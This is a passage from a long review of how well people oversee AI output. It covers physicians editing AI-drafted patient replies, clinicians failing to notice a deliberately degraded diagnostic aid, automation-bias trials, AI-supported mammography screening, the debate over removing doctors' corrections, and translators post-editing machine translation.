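In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by an AI and some by physicians. Senior doctors rated the two groups equal in overall quality. They rated the AI-based summaries as more complete, but also as containing slightly more invented content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. So false statements from a draft can remain after a doctor edits it, and doctors leave things out with or without a draft. This makes it harder to blame the drafts for everything the physicians missed in Biro's study, where two of the four errors were failures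 to recognise an emergency. However, the omissions in the summaries were probably minor, so they are weak evidence of whether an unaided doctor would overlook ketoacidosis.

### How often real drafts are wrong

In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts were wrong. If errors are rarer in real inboxes, fewer will reach patients, but doctors will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported in 2024 that 7% of replies drafted by GPT-4, a model now several generations old, were unsafe if left unedited. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) examined 1,570 drafts written for real messages at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025. Another AI checked each draft against a list of 59 kinds of error, with similar past messages and clinicians' replies for reference, and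 found at least one error in 307 drafts, or about 20%.

The true share is probably higher, because a physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the AI judge found errors in only 36. The researchers had deliberately included many drafts that the software had flagged, so the physician's count can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary drafts. Many of the errors were also much milder than anything unsafe. They included lack of empathy and messages that were too short, as well as missed emergencies and details from the wrong patient's record.

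*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems at the Mayo Clinic. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages that called for clinical judgment, without knowing which system wrote each draft. They judged that about 28% of the drafts from Epic's built-in tool needed no editing, compared with about 70% for two systems that the hospital ran itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hospital's systems searched the patient's records more widely, which Cao and colleagues think may explain part of the difference.

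Better drafts still contained details that looked dangerous. All three systems advised one man with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for his situation. A Gemini draft mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's record. Cao and colleagues did not count such errors systematically, so the 30% of drafts that needed editing is not an error rate, and some of the other 70% may have contained errors that the raters missed. The raters were six specialists with the record open, yet they agreed much less about correctness than about empathy, so any error rate will depend heavily on who does the rating.

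### What clinicians do with drafts at work

Biro's physicians had to work from the drafts, but physicians in a real clinic can ignore them and often do. Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. The staff clicked "Start with Draft" for 19.4% of the drafts they were shown, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model.

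The low figure may mean that clinicians are picky, but an audit log doesn't record whether they read the drafts they didn't use. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that clinicians filter out the worse drafts. Stanford's clinicians used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts, and the AI judge found 0.27 errors per draft in those, against 0.69 in the ones they discarded. The difference was largest for fairly obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

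Subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. Chen and colleagues had expected this, and it fits with Biro's results, but the differences were about one percentage point or less. The used drafts contained 36 errors in total, so one or two cases could account for the differences. The comparison also uses the drafts as the AI wrote them, and clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending.

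Discarding drafts may protect patients more than editing them does. Suppose 20 drafts in 1,000 are dangerous and clinicians choose which ones to use without noticing the danger. If they use 19.4% of drafts, about four of those they use will be dangerous, and if editing catches a third of these, between two and three will reach patients. If they use 58%, nearly eight will reach patients at the same catch rate. The higher rate comes from a Dutch hospital, where clinicians chose to start from the draft for 58% of messages (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*). When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its text ended up in the reply.

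Hospitals that buy drafting software will try to get clinicians to use it more. Whether clinicians then have time to check the drafts depends on how much time the drafts save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several trials in working clinics, including one led by Patricia Garcia and one led by Ming Tai-Seale. The table compares those two trials with the New York and Dutch results.

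| Trial | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 75 staff | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds per reply with a draft, 355 without |
| Dutch hospital | 58% | Faster writing, slower reading, no overall saving |
| Garcia and colleagues, 162 staff | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, 122 physicians | Not given | Slower reading, no change in replying time, longer replies |

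Even the 24 seconds saved in New York may be an overestimate, because clinicians presumably chose drafts for messages that were easy to answer. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, and those drafts gave staff more to read. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians with drafts replied sooner but did no less work after hours. In Garcia's trial, however, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly, even though they spent just as long on their messages.

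### Why a doctor might send a draft as it stands

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a university press release from July 2026, warns that physicians may take longer to edit AI drafts than to write the replies themselves. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff. The paper behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), supports a narrower claim. The researchers used 144,000 of those conversations to train models and drew their tests from the rest. They did not time anyone, and the hospital does not let the models draft replies to live messages.

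Seegmiller and colleagues used software to compare each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. The software counted the content that the clinician could have kept and the content they would have had to delete or add. The best commercial system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what a good reply contains, covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only a fifth of its own text was useful. The researchers estimate that a draft like this would reduce editing by about 26%.

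Even a reply written by another clinician would have reduced it by only 24%, so that result is not as poor as it sounds. Much of what a doctor changes is therefore a matter of judgment or taste, and a heavily edited draft was not necessarily wrong.

Clinicians asked about the patient's symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. This difference matters for safety because a draft that explains the symptoms reads as a finished answer, and the doctor has to think of the missing question unprompted. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

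Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the paper, says that doctors who have to change 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than if they had written the message themselves. He guesses that they need to be changing less than 30% before drafts help substantially. By the paper's measure, even the best systems left about three quarters of the editing to do. But Burdick also says that physicians report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. None of these figures comes from measuring actual editing time, which Dartmouth plans to study next.

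An AI draft saves a careful doctor only the typing. To write a reply, the doctor reads the patient's message, looks at the record, decides what to say and types it. To review a draft properly, the doctor still has to do the first three steps, then read the draft and fix it. The real replies in Seegmiller's data averaged 55 words, which take about a minute and a half to type at an ordinary speed, and reading a long draft can use up much of that time.

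Doctors save far more time by skipping the patient's record and the thinking than by using the drafts carefully. They can skim a draft and send it if it sounds sensible. The temptation is stronger than it was for the checkers who had to type a corrected figure, because a doctor who rejects a draft has to write a whole reply. Discarding a bad draft early is safe and fairly quick. The risk is greatest when a draft looks good enough to keep, because the doctor has already accepted most of it and only the checking remains. If managers expect the software to save time, and careful use saves almost none, doctors can meet that expectation only by checking less.

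*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of which changes take physicians longest. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling changes took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hurried physician therefore saves the most time per message by skipping the clinical corrections, which are the ones most likely to protect a patient.

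There is evidence that many doctors don't simply send the AI's draft as written. In one of the trials that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent 2.6% with little or no editing, or about one in seven of those they used. In Tai-Seale's trial, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. Review can also produce a better reply than either the doctor or the AI would write alone. In a simulated test with 13 retina specialists, replies that combined a specialist's work with GPT-4's scored highest for quality, and the specialists reported saving time. However, they were answering 21 questions in their own narrow field, which is very different from handling a family doctor's inbox.

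Software could direct a doctor's attention to the drafts that need it. Chen and colleagues built their AI judge partly to flag errors before a clinician sees the draft. Measured against the physician's labels for the same 100 messages, it found 59 of 102 errors and raised 75 false alarms. Biro's physicians caught a smaller share, about one third, though the errors they reviewed were different and mostly more serious. But with more false alarms than real ones, a doctor has more to read and a reason to start ignoring the alarms. The doctor may also assume that a draft with no alarm is safe to send.

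## Doctors overseeing a diagnostic system that starts to fail

The models that draft replies to patients make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. A diagnostic system can also get much worse while doctors are using it, after a technical fault, a cyberattack or a change in the kind of patient who comes in. A hospital that relies on human review needs its doctors to correct individual mistakes and to notice when the system has broken.

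Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people can detect when a diagnostic AI starts to fail. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI whose recommendations became steadily less reliable. The paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, but the researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024. They call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

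### Forty heart sounds

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to control how many were wrong. They divided the recordings into four blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal heart sounds, and used a pilot to make the blocks similarly difficult. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, participants also heard one recording while looking at the visual trace of another, which should have been a further sign that something was wrong.

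Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58.3% of the errors there, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

Only six participants (12.5%) reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Participants also rated their trust in the system after every fifth recording, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral. The average fell from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last, so even the block in which all ten recommendations were wrong did not make the average participant distrust the AI.

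Participants had done harm in the first block too, by correcting the AI too often. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%, but they scored 81.5%, so they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one. If they caught wrong recommendations as often as they did in the last block, the break-even rule implies that reviewers like these reduce errors only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

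### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing. They listened to each recording, classified it and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then listen again and change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. Cognitive forcing is meant to get people to form their own view first, so that they treat the AI's answer as further evidence instead of starting from it and looking for reasons to agree.

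Cognitive forcing, which made participants decide before seeing the AI's answer, brought no overall benefit. In the last of the four blocks, those participants scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is quite uncertain on its own. Judging from the spread of scores, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so there may be no real difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it does harm.

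Participants' accuracy before seeing the AI's recommendation held steady across all four blocks, so they had not become worse at hearing abnormal hearts. But their confidence in those initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Many gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to overestimate the AI and so doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not design the experiment to test it.

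Participants had only two answers to choose from, so in the last block the system, which was always wrong, contradicted every correct classification and confirmed every incorrect one. Participants weren't told which answers were right, so when the system disagreed, they could conclude either that it had broken or that they were bad at the task. They had an accuracy figure of 96% for the system, while most rated their own ability with a stethoscope as middling.

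Research led by Orson Xu at Columbia University also supports forming a view before seeing the AI's answer. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, assessed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people who saw the AI's answer first, including physicians, deferred to it more. But the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to bad advice more than experienced doctors did.

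Given that last result, the heart-sound participants may have done badly because so many were students. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but their study had 11 experienced doctors, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Two tests of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, or no less accurate than the person alone. The table shows the results of both tests for each block.

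| Block | AI alone | Participants with AI | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as unaided participants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI, below unaided participants | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI, below unaided participants | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% | Yes | No |

The "yes" for unaided accuracy in block 1 is an inference, because the paper reports a shortfall only in the other three blocks. The unaided scores come only from the half of the participants who decided first.

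No block passed both tests, but the researchers require only one, so by their definition oversight succeeded in every block, including the last. That definition seems too lenient, because beating an AI that is always wrong takes no skill, and a doctor working with a better AI can match an unaided doctor while rejecting many of the AI's correct answers.

In the tests, accuracy would have been higher without the participants when the AI was working well, and higher without the AI when it was failing. A hospital could use this result to decide which to remove, but only if someone knew whether the AI was failing, and most of the participants did not know.

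A real malfunction would probably differ from the one in this study. The AI failed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and participants had only the sound, its visual trace and a few details about the patient. A doctor at the bedside also knows the patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, which might expose a wrong answer. But a real system might have worked well for months before it failed, the decline might be slower or come and go, and the doctor would be busy. The last block also combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

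### Who could notice that a system is failing

Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers, who can compare thousands of cases, to share the responsibility. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports a failure that shows why this might be necessary. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been using it without recognising how poor it was. Each of them saw one alert at a time and had no alert to judge when the model missed a case.

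Sánchez proposes that hospitals study how often doctors disagree with or override an AI, as a possible warning sign, though nobody has yet shown that this works. Cognitive forcing would make this monitoring easier because it records each doctor's judgment before they see the AI's answer. Suppose doctors making a yes-or-no diagnosis are right 80% of the time unaided, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with the AI in 74% of cases if it is 90% accurate, in 50% if it is 50% accurate, and in 20% if it is always wrong. A program that pooled these comparisons across a hospital could detect the drop in agreement even if no individual doctor suspected a problem. Overrides recorded after doctors have seen the AI's answer would be less informative, since doctors who defer to a broken system rarely override it.

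### Wrong advice given to physicians trained in AI

Training is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

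*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened through the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal. The recommendation cited results from an electrical muscle test that appeared nowhere in the case, so a physician could have caught the mistake by looking for the test.

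Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with corrupted advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole loss, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

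Sánchez points out that every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the damage. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone. Some of the gap may exist because the corrupted group didn't get the help the other group received. Bihorac describes a 2023 American study that made this comparison. When 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level if they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

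Pointing physicians to the doubtful cases seems more promising. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them again corrupted. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the improvement could be as small as 1.4 points. It also depends on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong, because a fault that all the models share would get a green light.

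People can also be misled by bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Why the Swedish mammography trial went well

The best evidence that doctors do better with AI comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it, the usual practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the two radiologists without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the false alarm rate was the same. AI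 support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but chance could explain the difference. The trial's three published analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* explains that the AI in this trial, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas on the images. It did not produce a diagnosis for a radiologist to approve. About a tenth of examinations receive each score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk examination, and two read each high-risk one. If only a score of 10 counts as high risk, that makes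 about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is almost exactly what the trial measured.

So a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI mainly determined which ones got a further reading. Screening finds only five or six cancers per 1,000 women, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. Radiologists have more reason to keep looking when they read a small high-risk group that contains many of the cancers. The AI's marks are also quick to check, because the radiologist only has to look at the marked area. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. The heart-sound participants got only a verdict of normal or abnormal, with nothing to show where in the recording the problem was.

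Bad advice can mislead radiologists reading mammograms. In the 2023 *Radiology* experiment, 27 radiologists saw a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Errors were far more frequent than in any system a hospital would use, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening, but it is large enough to suggest that showing radiologists a verdict is risky.

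The Swedish workflow easily passes one of the two tests of oversight, the comparison with unaided doctors. Nobody can apply the other test, a comparison with the AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by the AI. The trial also tested the workflow only while the AI was working. If Transpara began to miss cancers, it would give them low scores, and those women would lose their second radiologist when they needed one. The remaining radiologist might miss the cancers too. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had failed to flag them.

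Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design less exposed to this failure. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. If the AI started to miss cancers, the two human readings would be unaffected, but this design does not save radiologists' time.

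### Whether doctors should correct a better machine

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who think that doctors should not correct AI at all on some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their argument that AI already does better than doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They add that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor correcting such a system will add more errors than they remove. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

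They support the claim about correction mainly with a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. In an example from Sánchez's review, physicians diagnosing complex written cases scored 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

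The essay offers two reasons for this. One is algorithm aversion, the distrust of machine advice, which appears to be strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skill.

The first block of the heart-sound experiment supports the argument, since participants reduced accuracy from 90% to 81.5%. The last block counts against it, because accuracy would have been zero without the participants. If a system is always in one of those two states, and we take the scores at face value, a reviewer like these participants improves overall accuracy only if the system is completely broken more than about 13% of the time. Few hospitals would knowingly keep using a system that failed that often. Routine human correction therefore seems to lose more accuracy than it saves, provided that someone else is watching for failure. If nobody is, a breakdown could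 continue for months, and average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it would do.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that most of the evidence measures steps in care, often with simulated patients, and that improving those steps does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics that Ranji cites, AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. According to Medical Economics, the essay also acknowledges the reliance on simulations.

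The physician Robert Wachter agrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that doctors sometimes hinder an AI that has a well-prepared set of facts, but he doubts that patients can supply those facts unaided. He cites an Oxford study in which laypeople consulting an AI got much worse diagnoses than the same AI produced from written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness and left out important details. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations, yet made worse ones themselves. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it concerns the quality of the recommendations, not what happened to the patients.

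Other critics think the essay misses what doctors are for. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, who doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnosis. They argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and that a person must answer for that choice. But they say this accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends would not meet that standard, so their argument supports human review only when it is careful.

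Responsibility for the outcome can also distort a doctor's review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a hypothetical endocrinologist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's output may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. A tool that raises many false alarms could therefore lead such a doctor to order many unnecessary biopsies, even if the doctor's own judgment was usually correct.

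Some of the essay's authors would profit if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's involvement. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These financial interests don't refute the 106 experiments, which other people conducted. The weaker part of the case is the condition that AI be "consistently" better, because a hospital has to establish this for its own patients and keep checking that it holds.

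### Losing the skill to check

Doctors need some ability to diagnose on their own to catch a machine's mistakes. Natali (2025) describes the move from diagnosing patients to validating an AI's recommendations as a form of deskilling, in which doctors gradually lose technical skill and clinical judgment. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators.

Sánchez's search found only one direct study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and they continued to perform some colonoscopies without AI. In these unassisted procedures, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the drop remained after adjustment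 for other factors.

The researchers did not assign centres to AI at random, so different patients, the season or some other change may account for part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the endoscopists may instead have become less watchful once they were used to a machine that marked suspicious spots. In that case, they might recover quickly. The AI also helps while it is on. In one randomised trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

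Emanuel and co-authors count deskilling as a reason to rely on AI alone, since it makes human reviewers less useful over time. But a hospital that may have to switch off a broken system should see deskilling as a reason to keep its doctors in practice. Deskilling also makes it harder to test oversight by comparing doctors who use the AI with unaided doctors. If doctors' unaided skill declines, a doctor working with the AI can pass that test more easily without the two having improved, so a hospital would need to record how well its doctors perform before it introduces the AI.

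Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors decide before they see the AI's answer may help preserve their skill, even though it did not improve accuracy in the experiment. Deciding first would also take more time, which is much of what hospitals hope to save by using AI.

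## Translators correcting machine translation

Checking AI drafts is now much of the job for many translators, rather than an extra duty as it is for doctors. An agency runs a text through a translation system, and the translator corrects, or "post-edits", the result, usually with the original and the machine's version in adjacent columns. Human review ought to work well here, because the translator has all the source material on the screen, can change any word, and is trained in the skill required.

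Light post-editing aims for an understandable text with the right meaning, even if it sounds clumsy, while full post-editing aims for the standard of a good human translation. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of corrected translations, reproduces typical instructions for full post-editing. The result must be accurate, use the approved terms, have no grammatical errors and read "as if written in the target language". The instructions require linguists to compare the machine's suggestion with the source. They also list typical machine errors, such as word order copied from the source, odd punctuation and mismatched word endings. An editor can spot many of these errors without reading the source, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is much harder to spot that way.

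Agencies commonly pay translators by the word, and pay a lower rate for post-editing because the machine has done part of the work. At half the usual rate, a translator must correct twice as many words an hour to earn the same. The machine may not save that much effort. In an experiment by Yamada (2019), *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, students rated the effort of correcting a text at 79% of the effort of translating one themselves. If professionals feel the same, they earn less for the same effort whenever the discount is more than about a fifth.

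Payment by the word also means that translators earn nothing extra for a correction. Leaving a doubtful sentence alone takes no effort, while fixing it might take ten minutes of research. Similarly, the checkers who had to type a new emissions figure to reject a wrong one had less work if they accepted it. Hourly pay removes the pressure to leave sentences alone. Paying for the amount of text changed would reverse it, but would also reward needless changes, some of which would make good sentences worse.

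*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a professional who called post-editing "often poorly paid" and said that it leaves translators less in touch with the text. However, the study found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text. It compared fast translators with slow ones, so it doesn't establish what happens when a careful translator has to hurry.

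### What editors corrected, missed and added

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted what post-editors did to each machine translation error. Three systems (DeepL, Systran and eTranslation) translated English abstracts of research papers on natural language processing into French. One group of editors had 16 specialists in the subject, and the other had four people from a master's programme in specialised translation, who could include students, professors and working translators. Both groups were told to make the text fit for a French-language journal without using machine translation tools.

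The researchers then marked every error in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

| | Specialists | Translator group |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors added | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

The groups differed mainly in how many errors they left unchanged. When they changed a faulty passage, the specialists got it right 89% of the time and the translator group 85%. So most of the translator group's shortfall came from errors they didn't notice or chose not to change.

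Both groups introduced about one new error for every eight they corrected. Specialists also made 99 harmless changes to passages that were already correct, and the translator group made 49. When changing a correct passage, specialists therefore introduced an error a quarter of the time, and the translator group did so about a third of the time.

Review clearly helped these abstracts, which started with around 15 errors each. But if the editors kept correcting the same share of errors and adding the same number of new ones, post-editing would add more errors than it removed once the machine made fewer than about two per abstract. The real threshold is probably lower, because people change less when the draft is better. Both groups made the fewest changes to translations from DeepL, the best of the three systems.

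Minder and colleagues also scored each text out of 100, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, per 100 words of the original. The machine translations averaged 61.7. After editing, the specialists' versions averaged 87.2 and the translator group's 77.9. All the remaining critical errors were in one text edited by a member of the translator group, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups. In an abstract of ordinary length, each critical error would lower the translator group's average by only 0.7 points, so it would take more than a dozen to account for the gap.

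COMET, a widely used program that estimates translation quality, missed most of this improvement. Its scores rose by less than one point after editing by either group. An agency that relied on COMET might have concluded that the editing was hardly worth paying for.

### Knowledge, interest and sixty abstracts each

The researchers encouraged the specialists to edit abstracts of their own publications, so the study can't show that subject knowledge matters more than translation skill. An author knows what the abstract is supposed to mean before reading the translation, and also cares how it will look to colleagues. Either could explain why the specialists left fewer errors uncorrected. If knowledge made the difference, an agency should hire people who know the subject, but if interest did, a hired specialist with no stake in the text might miss as many errors as anyone else.

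Workload may also have mattered, since anyone's attention might slip after editing dozens of abstracts about computational linguistics. Across the whole study, including texts that only one group edited, the 16 specialists produced 95 post-edits, or about six each, while the four people in the translator group produced 242, or about 60 each.

Minder and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the translator group changed less. People who train in post-editing learn to make only necessary changes, and the translators may have lacked the knowledge to see that a term was wrong. The specialists work in the field that builds translation systems, so they may know better than most academics how such systems go wrong. With four people in a group, one weak editor can also shift the average a lot.

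The machine translations contained 4.5 to 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. The specialists reduced this to 1.6 and the translator group to 2.6. But a larger share of the errors in the specialists' versions involved content, such as omissions, than in the translator group's. Having both the author and a translator read the text might catch more errors than either would alone, though the study didn't test this.

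### Why fluent errors are harder to see

Yamada's experiment shows how better machine translation can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. In 2014, Yamada had 43 Japanese students correct a translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. The translation came from Google's older statistical system, whose output was often visibly broken. Google then introduced a neural system whose output read much more naturally, and in 2017 Yamada gave its translation of the same passage to 28 similar students.

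The students corrected 77% of the 31 major errors in the older translation and 68% of the 10 in the newer one. Despite the lower correction rate, the newer translation still led to a better final text, in which the average student left 3.2 major errors, compared with 6.9 for the older one.

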